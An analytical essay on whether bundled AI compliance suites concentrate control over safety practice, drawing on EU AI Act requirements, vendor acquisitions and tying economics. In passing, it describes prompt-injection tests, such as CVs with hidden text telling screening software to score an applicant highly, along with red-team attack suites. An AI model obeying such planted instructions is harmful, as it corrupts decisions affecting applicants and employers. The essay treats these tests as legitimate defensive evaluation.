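# Does bundling compliance tools concentrate control over AI safety practice?

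## What a compliance suite does, and the argument that it concentrates control

A compliance suite is software that helps an organisation check and document whether its AI systems meet the law, outside standards and its own policies. It combines three functions. Governance records list the organisation's AI systems, who is responsible for them and which approvals each has received. Evaluation uses structured tests to check what a system does, before or after release. Live monitoring logs the system in use and can block some inputs or outputs. A suite may be one product or several linked products from one vendor. A firm that sells only one of the functions, such as safety testing, is a specialist vendor. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), from the professional association IAPP, makes much the same distinction between "full-stack" offerings and specialised components.

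Gartner, a company that advises technology buyers, forecasts in *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) that spending on AI governance platforms, a common trade name for these products, will reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030. That is small for a software market. But Europe's main AI law requires an "appropriate" level of safety without giving a figure, and a suite can include specific tests and pass marks. If most companies get those from a handful of vendors, the vendors may in effect be deciding which safety practices count as adequate.

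### One company and its suite

Imagine a ten-person company that sells software for screening job applications. The software scores each applicant's CV against the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist. A large employer wants to buy the software, and its purchasing department wants evidence that the product is accurate, fair and secure. The seller has no compliance specialist, so it subscribes to a compliance suite.

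The user of a compliance suite first registers an AI system by filling in a form with its purpose, data sources, version, owner and deployment status. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, a catalogue of 54 products, lists a registry like this among the category's eight mandatory features, along with approval workflows, audit trails and the enforcement of policies while a system runs.

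Then the company assigns a legal risk class. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, sets duties for AI systems according to the risks they pose. Recruitment is one of its high-risk areas, but small differences in what a product does can change its class. In worked examples from the European Commission, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even when the recruiter can override the ranking. A tool that only organises the contents of CVs into a searchable database falls under an exception for narrow procedural tasks, and so does an interview scheduler. The screening company's product ranks people, so the high-risk rules will cover it from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. The suite's questionnaire should lead to the same classification if the vendor wrote good questions.

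The suite then tests the software on sample CVs, some with the names swapped, some with hidden text telling the software to score the applicant highly, and some with the same content in a different layout. The software might fail the layout test if the same CV in two layouts gets scores more than two points apart, out of a hundred. Somebody has to choose that threshold, because the law doesn't set one. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and tells providers to declare their accuracy levels and metrics, but it contains no number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions, and an engineering guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, points out that the Act does not clearly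 define its key terms.

Once the employer starts using the software, the suite logs every ranking with the time and the software version. It also filters what recruiters type, and would block a request to leave out everyone over fifty. Lauren Kornutick, a Gartner analyst, argues that systems and rules both change too quickly for occasional audits to be enough. The Act also requires a plan for monitoring after release. The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

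The company then needs to connect its results and logs to the rules. To auditors, a "control" is a specific safeguard that somebody can check, such as a required test before release. A suite's control library is its built-in list of controls, each matched to clauses of laws and standards. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, shows how a clause becomes a control. It turns the clause's open-ended duty into yes/no items, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. A company with mediocre results could truthfully answer yes to that item.

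Gartner Peer Insights also expects a suite to cover frameworks and standards beyond the Act, and it gives two main examples. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023 and is now revising. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard that sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, roughly its policies, responsibilities and review routines.

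NIST's guidance fits awkwardly into a control library because *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", but people still make checklists from it. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matched a home-made set of controls to the framework's 72 items and counted 47 as met directly and 25 as met in part. Saxton dates the AI-assisted draft to 9 November 2026 and the review to the next day. Writing a mapping can therefore be quick, and the harder part may well be getting other people to accept it.

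Finally, the company exports a report for the employer or an auditor, with the risk class, the test results, the logs and the clauses that each of them supports. The report shows that the software passed the layout test, but it doesn't show whether two points was a sensible margin, and a busy reader may never consider that.

Real products look fairly similar on paper. Holistic AI, a vendor, describes its suite as automating approvals, mapping controls to regulatory requirements, keeping audit evidence and applying controls to AI in production. There is also some evidence that buyers benefit. In a Gartner survey of 360 organisations in 2025, those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance. (Organisations that already take governance seriously are probably also the ones that buy platforms, so the software itself may explain only part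 of that.)

### Where the two-point margin gets its authority

A legal requirement binds the company whether it likes it or not. Article 15 is one, but it stops at "appropriate".

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body adopts through its own procedure, and following it is usually voluntary. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, EU legislation has set the essential requirements and European standards have supplied the technical detail. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the Act's high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract, with industry experts drafting the standards that make them concrete. When the European Commission accepts such a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that complies with it gets a "presumption of conformity". This "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities", according to the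 Commission's *General FAQ*.

A de facto standard is a practice that most firms follow because others use or expect it, with no law or standards body behind it.

For now, the two-point margin could only be a de facto standard. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, EN 18286 on quality management for providers of AI systems, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rest were still under development that month. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) names hiring as a key example of high-risk use. The screening company therefore has an official standard for how it organises its quality work, but none for how steady its scores should be. ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide one either. Its goals and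 definitions, in the Commission's view, do not match even the quality management system that the Act requires.

### How vendors join the functions together

Bundling means selling two or more products together at one price, whether or not customers can also buy them separately. The screening company might pay one subscription fee for records, tests and monitoring. Tying is stricter because the vendor sells one product, such as monitoring, only to customers who also buy another, such as records.

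A vendor can bundle products through technical integration, without a special price or condition of sale, by building them to work smoothly together. The suite's own layout test then writes its result straight into the right part of the report, while a specialist's result might arrive as a PDF that somebody has to upload and match to clauses by hand. A ten-person team with no compliance officer might choose the suite's test to avoid that work, even if the specialist's is better. Vendors can also build connections to outside tools. Gartner Peer Insights lists interoperability as another mandatory feature, and its examples of what a suite might connect to include outside security-testing tools.

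### Three things "concentration" can mean

There might be few sellers of suites, few authors of the tests and thresholds inside them, or few parties able to change what companies actually do. One dominant vendor could be all of these at once, which makes them easy to confuse. But they can come apart. Keep the layout test and imagine some different markets:

- Two vendors sell every suite. Both offer dozens of layout tests from universities and testing firms, and customers pick the test and set the margin themselves. This market has few sellers, but many authors and many people who can change the practice.
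- Forty vendors sell suites, and all forty include the same layout test with the same two-point margin, because one laboratory published it first and copying was easy. Any customer can edit the margin, and employers don't mind. Here only the authors are few.
- Forty vendors sell suites with tests from hundreds of contributors. Large employers, however, accept only reports that follow the latest edition of one catalogue, and a small committee decides what goes into each edition. There are plenty of sellers and authors, but only the committee can change the practice.

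These are caricatures, but parts of them exist. Credo AI, which sells a governance platform, has brought an independent standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, into its product, so one organisation can sell a suite while another writes the tests. Questions about who writes the standards also come up where nobody is selling a suite. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns the bodies that draft the official European standards. The European Commission's *Article 41* also allows the Commission itself to adopt common specifications in some circumstances. One public body could then change practice across the market without selling anything.

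### The argument

The case that bundling concentrates control over practice has four premises:

1. Firms obtain much of their safety tooling in packages.
2. Packages put specialist vendors at a disadvantage.
3. A package's tests and thresholds become what buyers, auditors and regulators accept.
4. Leaving a package is costly, so its owner can alter or neglect a practice without losing customers.

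Therefore a few suppliers decide what counts as adequate safety.

The cost in premise 4 is a switching cost, meaning the money, time and records a customer loses by changing supplier. After two years, the screening company might have its whole test history in one vendor's format, along with approvals and logs that its customers' auditors have already seen.

Premises 1 and 2 are about sellers, premise 3 is about whose tests and thresholds prevail, and premise 4 is about who can change the practice. The word "few" in the conclusion depends heavily on premise 2. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) covers 46 vendor families and offers. If all of them had captive customers and wrote their own tests, there would be dozens of small authorities on what counts as adequate, and control would hardly be concentrated. Control would rest with a few only if most of the vendors disappeared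 or those that remained used the same tests. In the second case, the power might belong to whoever wrote the tests, who need not be a supplier of suites.

No known study measures this whole chain in AI, so each premise needs its own evidence.

Premise 1 would be doubtful if most firms assembled their own mix of tools, such as a specialist's tests and a spreadsheet. Gartner forecasts that large enterprises will run an average of ten governance, risk and compliance products by 2028, up from eight in 2025. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because the count covers far more than AI, some of the ten products may themselves be bundles, and a ten-person company buys differently from a large enterprise.

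The best test of premise 2 is what happens when a suite vendor adds a function that specialists already sell. If the specialists keep their customers, or gain new ones by integrating with suites, the premise looks wrong. If they lose customers because the suite has better tests, the cause is ordinary competition rather than bundling.

Premise 3 would be weaker if the people who receive the reports challenged the vendor's choices. Employers might insist on their own tests, auditors might rerun the vendor's tests with stricter margins, or a regulator might reject a common default as too lax. The premise would also be weaker if the missing European standards, once published, included figures for accuracy and robustness, since vendors would then be copying numbers from a public document.

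Premise 4 is harder to check, because a low rate of switching could mean either that customers are satisfied or that they can't easily leave. It would help to know about portability, the ability to move tests, logs and evidence to another tool in usable form. The best evidence would be a case where a vendor let an important test go out of date and its customers noticed. Gartner expects the market to consolidate and warns that some products may stop meeting their users' needs as a result. If that happens and the users leave with their records intact, premise 4 is probably false.

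## Which AI safety tools are now sold together

Vendors are bundling AI safety tools. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, plans to add security tests and compliance reports to the platform on which its customers build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). CrowdStrike, a large security company, agreed in November 2026 to buy two specialist companies, one that tests AI systems for weaknesses and one that traces what agents do. But Premise 1 is about customers, and it is much harder to find out what they buy, because vendors publish long lists of features and very few sales figures.

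### Four kinds of seller

The research firm Frontier says that compliance software, data governance, AI evaluation, security and several other product categories are converging. The sellers started in different categories, which still affects what their packages do well.

AI developers and cloud companies add safety tools to the AI systems that customers already run on their models or servers. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build automated security tests into OpenAI Frontier, its platform for building and running agents. The tests would look for prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text an agent reads), data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour outside the customer's own policy. The platform would also document the tests and track changes over time to help customers meet compliance expectations, so it would cover evaluation and much of the record-keeping. The research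 firm's directory also lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

Security companies' bundles start with defence against attacks. CrowdStrike's Falcon platform already includes Falcon Guardian, which protects agents while they run, and the company has announced a "kill switch" that lets a person stop any agent from outside the model. CrowdStrike is also buying Dreadnode and Fiddler, and with both, Falcon would have tests, live monitoring and some governance records. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) reports that Dreadnode's software runs more than a hundred known attacks against models and agents before release, ranks the weaknesses by severity and maps them to frameworks including NIST's. Fiddler's software traces an agent's decisions, flags made-up answers and drifting behaviour, and creates records for audits.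 Falcon might still be a poor guide to the law, because, as Frontier points out, a product can reliably block an agent's action while containing little about the business obligation behind the block.

Established compliance-software firms such as OneTrust, Diligent and Archer start from documentation. Collibra is a similar firm that comes from data governance, which means tracking what data a company holds and who may use it. VentureBeat's *Collibra tackles the shadow AI problem with new governance application* describes a workflow, built on Collibra's older data platform, for registering, approving, documenting and monitoring AI uses across an organisation. None of these four functions tests what the AI system does. The workflow closely resembles the registry in the CV-screening company's suite.

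Independent governance firms, such as Credo AI and Holistic AI, specialize in AI compliance. Trail ML, a Munich startup, was one of these firms until Collibra bought it in October 2026. According to *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026), trail ML's software works out which rules apply to an AI system, checks whether the customer's controls work, and blocks an agent's action if it would break policy. It covers the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. It repeats its assessments whenever the underlying evidence changes, whereas a traditional review might happen once a year. If the screening company used it, a new version of the ranking software would presumably trigger a fresh assessment within hours.

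These descriptions come from the vendors or from reporters who rely on them, so they establish what is for sale but very little about how well it works. They also don't establish that the parts work together. "A common screen does not prove a common policy model," Frontier warns. For example, the screening company might tighten its layout margin from two points to one in a suite's testing part while the monitoring part still uses two. A buyer who saw both on one dashboard could easily miss the difference.

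Some packages also combine products from separate companies without an acquisition. CrowdStrike has connected Falcon to a compliance data interface from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Using logs that Anthropic supplies, CrowdStrike sells a service that lets customers monitor their staff's use of Anthropic's Claude models from inside Falcon.

### Who has bought whom

The quickest way for a vendor to complete a package is to buy a firm that makes the missing part. CrowdStrike has bought or agreed to buy three such firms in little more than a year. CrowdStrike (2025) announced the purchase of Pangea. According to Enterprise AI World's *CrowdStrike to Acquire Pangea to Secure Enterprise AI Development and Usage*, Pangea's technology extends Falcon to detecting and responding to attacks on AI. CrowdStrike (2026) presented Dreadnode as a way to find and fix weaknesses in AI systems before they reach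 production. The product of the third firm, Fiddler, will become Falcon Observe.

The table lists purchases that the buyer or the seller has announced.

| Announced | Buyer | Firm bought | What the firm adds | Status in the announcement or report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Detection of attacks on AI, and response to them | Agreement signed | CrowdStrike; Enterprise AI World |
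| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Tests of AI applications, including simulated attacks | Agreed, subject to closing conditions | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Collibra | trail ML | Legal mapping, checks on controls, blocking of agent actions | Bought | Stan, citing Collibra |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Tracing and evaluation of agents, audit records | Agreed, not yet closed | Otto |
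| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Automated attacks on models and agents before release | Agreed, not yet closed | CrowdStrike; Otto |

CrowdStrike expects both November deals to close in the last quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which had already begun when it reported third-quarter results on 23 November 2026.

There have probably been other purchases. Frontier's directory has joint entries for Check Point and Lakera, F5 and CalypsoAI, Snowflake and TruEra, and Dynatrace and Arize. A joint entry suggests that the smaller firm's product now belongs with the larger firm's, although it's weaker evidence than an announcement from either firm. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks between OpenAI and Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes vulnerabilities in open-source software, but such talks often end without a deal.

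The buyers are also combining. On the day it reported third-quarter results, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, a network security company, for $43.9 billion in shares. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, links the deal to CrowdStrike's wish to play a larger role in securing AI agents. Regulators still have to review the deal. If it goes through, a customer could buy protection for its laptops, network and AI agents from one supplier, and would have one more reason to use that supplier's AI tests too.

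The prices suggest that these buyers want more than a share of today's compliance market. According to Otto, the *Wall Street Journal* reported prices of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. The total of $495 million is slightly more than Gartner's forecast for all spending on AI governance platforms in 2026. CrowdStrike probably mainly wants a share of security budgets, which are far larger, with audit records as a useful extra. So the tests in a compliance report may well come from a company that designed them to stop hackers. Those tests could be excellent at catching prompt injection without checking whether a CV ranker treats two layouts alike.

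A specialist that sells for a reported $400 million has presumably done quite well, so being acquired doesn't mean that a firm was failing. What happens to the specialists that nobody buys depends on whether bundles shut out rivals, which is a separate question.

### Promptfoo and the end of OpenAI's hosted tests

The Promptfoo case deserves a closer look because it includes both a purchase and a forced move from one testing tool to another.

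Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024, and it had 23 staff by the time of the sale. Its main product is an open-source tool, whose code anyone may read, use and change. A developer writes test cases in a file, runs them against an AI application and sees which ones fail. The tool can also attack the application to look for weaknesses. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders reported that, by their own count, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, relied on it. A company could count toward the last figure if one team used the tool on one project, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the Fortune 500 test all their AI this way.

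On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy the firm and integrate its technology into OpenAI Frontier once the deal closed. OpenAI also promised to continue building the open-source project. The founders promised that the open tool would keep working with "any AI model or application", including those of OpenAI's competitors. Neither company specified a time limit or a staffing level for these promises.

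OpenAI already had its own testing service, called Evals. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of an AI model that sorts IT help requests into hardware, software and other. The developer uploads sample requests with the correct labels and chooses a "grader", a rule that decides whether an answer passes. Here, an answer passes if it matches the label. OpenAI's servers then run the model on each request, and a dashboard shows how many answers passed.

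On 3 June OpenAI told developers that it was closing the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 31 October as the date existing tests would become read-only and 30 November as the date the dashboard and programming interface would shut down. Developers had 150 days to edit their tests and 180 days before the shutdown. OpenAI recommended Promptfoo as the replacement and published a migration guide.

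If the CV-screening company had kept its layout test in Evals, each item would pair a CV in an unusual layout with the score the same CV got in a plain layout, and the grader would apply the two-point margin.

The company could reuse the CVs, the prompt and the choice of model, because both tools have the same basic parts. It would have to enter them by hand in a Promptfoo configuration file, since OpenAI's guide (2026) only explains how to recreate them manually. It would also have to rewrite the grader as a Promptfoo assertion, then check that the new version passes and fails the right items. For a rule as simple as a two-point margin, this might take an afternoon.

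Other tests would take longer. If the company used a language model to judge whether the software's written comments on applicants were fair, it would need to validate that judge again. It would also need to set up again any tools or agent workflows that the test relied on. OpenAI warns that scores based on similarity may differ between the two systems. The first Promptfoo run also starts a new series, separate from the old Evals runs, so a company that had been showing its customers a steady trend for two years would have to explain the break. A small change in the score that December might come from the new tool, the software or both.

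The guide seems to have offered an easier route at one point. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum user, cboisen, was looking for a button the guide mentioned for exporting a test as a runnable Promptfoo file. The user couldn't find it, and the available export option produced a file of past results. Another participant explained that such a file is useful for comparing old runs but doesn't contain enough to recreate the test. One user's experience is thin evidence about everybody else, but it illustrates how a customer can keep its past results and still lose the ability to produce more in the same way, which matters for portability.

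A failed migration might also go unnoticed. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, points out that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than a test that failed, especially if the automated checks before a release still show as passing. The screening company might ship several versions before anybody realised the layout test had stopped running.

There are two quite different ways to read all this.

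One worry is that a company that sells AI models gains control of a leading tool for finding faults in them. It could be slow to add an attack that works unusually well on its own products, or neglect support for competitors' models. There is no known evidence that OpenAI has done either. A more ordinary risk is that the best features go into OpenAI Frontier while the open tool gets basic maintenance. OpenAI's announcement leaves that possible, since the company promised to work on both but didn't say how it would divide the effort. The shutdown also shows that one supplier can end a testing service and leave all its users to rebuild.

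The reassuring interpretation is that Evals users now depend less on OpenAI than before. Their tests used to be stored in OpenAI's dashboard, which OpenAI could shut down and later decided to. A company using Promptfoo keeps its tests as files beside its own code and runs them on its own computers. If OpenAI neglected Promptfoo next year, the company would still have its tests and the last good version of the tool. How much protection open code gives in the longer run depends on who maintains it.

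The reassuring reading is more convincing for the tests that developers already have. OpenAI sent customers to portable files that also work with competitors' models, which would be an unlikely choice if it wanted to use testing to lock them in. The closure of Evals looks more like part of a wider cutback, since OpenAI announced on the same day in June that two other hosted developer products, a tool for building agents and a store for reusable prompts, would also close on 30 November. The worrying reading is more convincing for future tests, because OpenAI will have a large say in which new attacks and pass marks Promptfoo includes by default. It is also more convincing for customers who use the version built into OpenAI Frontier, because their reports and test histories will again be stored on the platform, much as they were with Evals.

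### How concentrated the market is

A simple count of vendors suggests that the market isn't concentrated, but the count depends heavily on which companies are included. Frontier's directory has 46 entries, ranging from IBM and SAP to small specialists, and the research firm says its survey is not a market-share study. The directory lists Fiddler and CrowdStrike separately, so it will lose an entry if their deal closes. It omits OpenAI, which agreed in March to buy one of the most widely used testing tools.

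Market shares would be much more informative, since 40 of the 46 might have hardly any customers, but no known source provides them. The only available figures are a handful from vendors, and some support premise 1 while others count against it.

As of March 2026, many large companies were getting at least some of their safety testing outside a package, which counts against the premise that these tools are sold together. Teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or over 125 companies, relied on Promptfoo, a specialist testing tool, before any suite owner had bought it. By comparison, Collibra has more than 700 customers, including 78 of the Fortune 500, according to Stan. Those figures cover everything Collibra sells, so probably far fewer use its AI governance product. Some companies will use a specialist's tests alongside a suite.

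CrowdStrike's results are evidence of bundling. George Kurtz, its chief executive, told investors in November that customers were consolidating on the Falcon platform, 24/7 Wall St. reports. He also said that Falcon Guardian had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within its first year. Kurtz has an incentive to describe customers as consolidating, but the revenue figure is stronger evidence that some are buying AI protection as an addition to a security platform they already have.

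Gartner's $492 million forecast is for AI governance platforms, while Falcon Guardian is a security product, so some or all of its revenue may fall outside Gartner's total. Falcon Guardian's $100 million therefore doesn't show that CrowdStrike has a fifth of the market. Any estimate of market share would have the same problem while the categories are merging. A vendor could look dominant or negligible depending on whether the estimate covers governance records alone or includes security monitoring.

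Premise 1 is well supported as a description of what vendors offer, and plausible as a description of where customers are heading. The word "much" is still unproven. Settling it would require purchasing records or a survey of companies on where their tests, logs and approvals each come from.

There is better data on the related question of which vendors supply companies with AI. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. In the reports published in 2025, Microsoft was the most frequently mentioned AI vendor, appearing in 98 reports, followed by Google with 47, Amazon with 42 and OpenAI with 38. Many other vendors, each named less often, together appeared in 154 reports, and 65 reports referred to an outside supplier without naming it.

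This count covers AI suppliers in general, not compliance tools, so a company that names Microsoft may only have bought an office assistant. The count also rests on a small share of the reports, since only 19.2% of those from 2025, about 300 of 1,561, mention an AI vendor. Microsoft appears in roughly a third of those 300, or 6% of the total. Jaworski and Sutton checked the classifier against passages labelled by a person and found that about a third of the passages it had marked as vendor mentions were not vendor mentions. They could not check the individual vendor names in the same way. Most of the evidence also comes from large companies, because reports from firms on AIM, London's market for smaller companies, were harder to obtain.

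*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, a much larger map of the industry, doesn't fill the gap. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They began their searches with 36 large model providers and caution that coverage is densest around those. A small firm that sells compliance software to employers could easily be missing, or appear only because it once announced a partnership with one of the 36.

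Concentration among AI suppliers could gradually spread to testing tools. If AI developers and cloud companies build tests and records into the platforms their customers already use, a company that runs its agents on Microsoft's or OpenAI's platform may use the tests that come with it instead of choosing a testing tool on its merits. So far this is a conjecture. Promptfoo's promise to support competitors' models makes it less likely, as do connections like the one between Claude and Falcon, which let a customer buy its AI from one company and its monitoring from another.

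## When selling tools together shuts out rivals

Premise 2, that packages put specialist vendors at a disadvantage, depends on what economists call foreclosure, in which a seller uses something other than a better or cheaper product to deny rivals the customers they need to compete. Economists have argued for decades about whether bundling can do this. The answer depends on conditions that could in principle be checked in the AI market.

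### Why a monopolist might gain nothing from tying

The sceptical view is called the Chicago argument, after the University of Chicago economists and lawyers who developed it. Suppose one vendor has a monopoly on governance records, many specialists sell equally good tests, and every customer needs one of each. The pair is worth $10,000 a year to a customer. Competition among the specialists keeps the price of a test at $2,000, which is what it costs to supply.

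The vendor can sell records alone for $8,000 and let customers buy their tests elsewhere. If it ties the two, selling them only as a pair, it can charge $10,000 but must spend $2,000 to supply the test, so it still earns $8,000. Tying doesn't raise its profit because it can already collect the only monopoly profit available through the price of records.

Tying can even lose the vendor money. If a specialist invents a test that makes the pair worth $11,000, at the same cost, the vendor can raise the price of records to $9,000, but only if customers are free to use that test. So a monopolist that ties probably does so because the combination is cheaper to supply or works better.

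The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that specialists sell at cost, that every customer uses the two products together, and that nobody threatens the vendor's monopoly on records. Each of the main replies to the argument drops at least one of these assumptions.

### How tying can pay after all

*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1990) dropped the assumption that rivals sell at cost. Garces (2012), in *An Introduction to Whinston's Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston*, describes it as the first formal demonstration that tying could foreclose competition. The result requires a second market with fixed costs of entry and imperfect competition. Testing AI systems looks like such a market, since a specialist has to pay researchers to find new attacks however many customers it has.

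Suppose the vendor builds its records and tests so that neither works without the other. If a customer leaves for a specialist's test, the vendor also loses its profit on records, so it has a strong reason to cut the price of the package. The specialist then sells fewer tests at a lower price and may no longer cover its fixed costs. The price cuts usually hurt the vendor too while the specialist survives, so the strategy is profitable mainly if the specialist leaves the market or never enters it. It works best if the vendor can't easily reverse it. It also tends to fail when nobody can use tests without the vendor's records, because the vendor then profits from good rival tests, as in the Chicago example.

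Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, dropped the assumption that the monopoly is secure. A firm that sells only tests today might use the income and customer relationships to build a records product in three years. If the vendor ties tests to records now, that firm never earns enough to build it. Tying can then be worthwhile even if it earns the vendor nothing extra this year. Their model focuses on entry costs and network externalities, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. For example, a report format is more useful when many auditors already know it. In slides on the US Justice Department's website, Waldman links the model to the department's case over Netscape, whose web browser was a potential threat to Microsoft's Windows monopoly.

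A seller may be able to foreclose a rival without driving it out of the market. De Cornière, of the Toulouse School of Economics, studies bundles sold under secret contracts to firms that compete with each other. In that setting, anti-competitive bundling can be profitable even if the rival stays in business. The market for compliance tools is fairly similar, because companies that sell CV-screening software compete with each other, and software vendors often negotiate prices privately with large customers.

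### A worked example with records and tests

In *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, Nalebuff (2004) considered a company with market power in two products and a rival that sells only one of them. By bundling the products, the company can protect both without pricing either low.

A suite vendor sells a governance tool and a testing tool. Each buyer values the governance tool at some amount g and the testing tool at some amount t. Both amounts are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither predicts the other. Supplying the tools costs nothing, and the vendor keeps its prices fixed whatever its rivals do. (It may help to think of 1 as $10,000 a year and to imagine a thousand buyers, so that a profit of 0.1 means $1 million.)

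If the vendor sells the governance and testing tools separately at 0.5 each, half the buyers buy each tool. The vendor earns 0.25 from each, or 0.5 in total. If a specialist then enters with an equally good testing tool and charges slightly less than 0.5, it takes every testing customer and earns about 0.25, while the vendor keeps the 0.25 from governance.

Now suppose the vendor sells only the pair, at a price of 1. Without a specialist, everyone whose two values add up to at least 1 buys it. That is half the buyers, so the vendor still earns 0.5. If a specialist enters and charges p for its test, each buyer has three options:

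- Buying nothing is worth 0.
- Buying the specialist's test is worth t − p.
- Buying the bundle is worth g + t − 1.

A buyer prefers the specialist's test to the bundle when t − p > g + t − 1, which simplifies to g < 1 − p. The value of testing, t, cancels out because the buyer gets a test either way. At any given price p, the choice depends on how much the buyer values the governance tool, which the specialist doesn't sell.

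So the specialist's customers are the buyers with g below 1 − p and t above p. Each condition holds for a share 1 − p of buyers, and the two are independent, so the specialist sells to (1 − p)² of them and earns p(1 − p)². Profit is highest at p = 1/3, where its slope, (1 − p)(1 − 3p), is zero. At that price the specialist sells to 4/9 of buyers and earns 4/27, or about 0.148.

The bundle sells to buyers whose g is at least 2/3 and whose two values add up to at least 1. At a given g, the share of buyers with a high enough t is g itself. A third of all buyers have g between 2/3 and 1, and their average g is 5/6, so the bundle sells to 5/18 of buyers. At a price of 1, the vendor earns 5/18, or about 0.278. The remaining 5/18 of buyers get nothing.

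| Vendor's offer | Does a specialist enter? | Vendor earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tools at 0.5 each | No | 0.5 | – |
| Two tools at 0.5 each | Yes | 0.25 | About 0.25 |
| Only the bundle, at 1 | No | 0.5 | – |
| Only the bundle, at 1 | Yes | 0.278 | At most 0.148 |

The bundle cuts the specialist's best possible income from about $2.5 million a year to about $1.5 million, so it keeps the specialist out of the market only if the yearly cost of running a testing company falls between those amounts. At $2 million a year, the specialist would enter against separate tools but not against the bundle. At $1 million, it would enter even against the bundle, and at $3 million it would stay out even if the tools were sold separately.

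The CV-screening company might value the governance tool at $8,000 and tests at $6,000. If the vendor sold the two separately, the company would switch to the specialist's test, which is just as good, as soon as it was cheaper. If the vendor sells only the bundle, the company stays with the vendor even when the specialist charges only $3,333, because it gains $4,000 by buying the bundle and about $2,700 by buying the specialist's test alone.

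The bundle hurts the specialist because the vendor refuses to sell the governance tool by itself. If the vendor also sold that tool separately at 0.5, buyers could combine it with the specialist's test, and the specialist would again earn about 0.25. A separate price of 0.95 would have the same effect as refusing to sell the tool separately.

### What changes the result

A company in a heavily regulated business probably wants both records and tests more than other companies do, but in the example, demand for one was unrelated to demand for the other. If every buyer valued the two tools equally, the specialist would sell only to buyers with values between p and 1 − p. It would earn p(1 − 2p), which is at most 0.125, so the bundle would be a slightly stronger barrier than in the example. At the opposite extreme, where the buyers who most want tests care least about records, the specialist's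 best profit returns to 0.25, so the bundle doesn't hold it back. The EU AI Act requires both testing and documentation for high-risk systems, so the first case seems closer to the truth for companies that the Act covers.

Fixed prices are a bigger assumption. If the vendor sells its tools separately and can cut prices freely, two identical testing tools start a price war, and both sellers earn nothing on tests. A specialist that foresees this stays out, even without a bundle. If instead the vendor sells only the bundle and the two firms set their prices at the same time, the bundle costs about 0.61, the specialist's test costs about 0.24, and the specialist earns a small profit of about 0.067. So with identical products and flexible prices, a specialist can compete more easily against the bundle than against separately sold tools. Real testing tools differ, which softens price wars, and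 a vendor with thousands of existing customers may not want to cut prices for all of them to stop one entrant. The fixed-price result is therefore more relevant to a specialist with a distinctive product facing a large vendor with a settled price list.

Specialists can also form their own bundle. Suppose the testing firm finds a partner with an equally good governance tool, and they charge slightly less than 1 for the two together. If the vendor keeps its price, the partners take all its customers and earn about 0.5 together, or 0.25 each if they split it evenly. They would have to agree on a price, connect their products and share the blame when something goes wrong. But the AI governance market has dozens of vendors, so a testing firm should have plenty of possible partners, unlike in a market where one company controls the product that everybody needs.

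### What buyers gain from one supplier

Some of a suite's advantages come from saving the buyer work, not from shutting out rivals. The screening company has to connect each tool to its software, check the supplier's security, agree on a contract and decide who may see applicants' data. With three suppliers, it does most of this three times. For a ten-person team, avoiding that extra work could easily matter more than a moderate difference in the quality of the tests.

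Shared logs can improve safety directly. If the live monitor records a CV with an unusual layout that gets a strangely low score, a suite can turn that CV into a test case the same day and rerun it on the next version. A separate testing firm would need an export in the right format and permission to receive an applicant's personal data, and a small company may not get round to arranging either.

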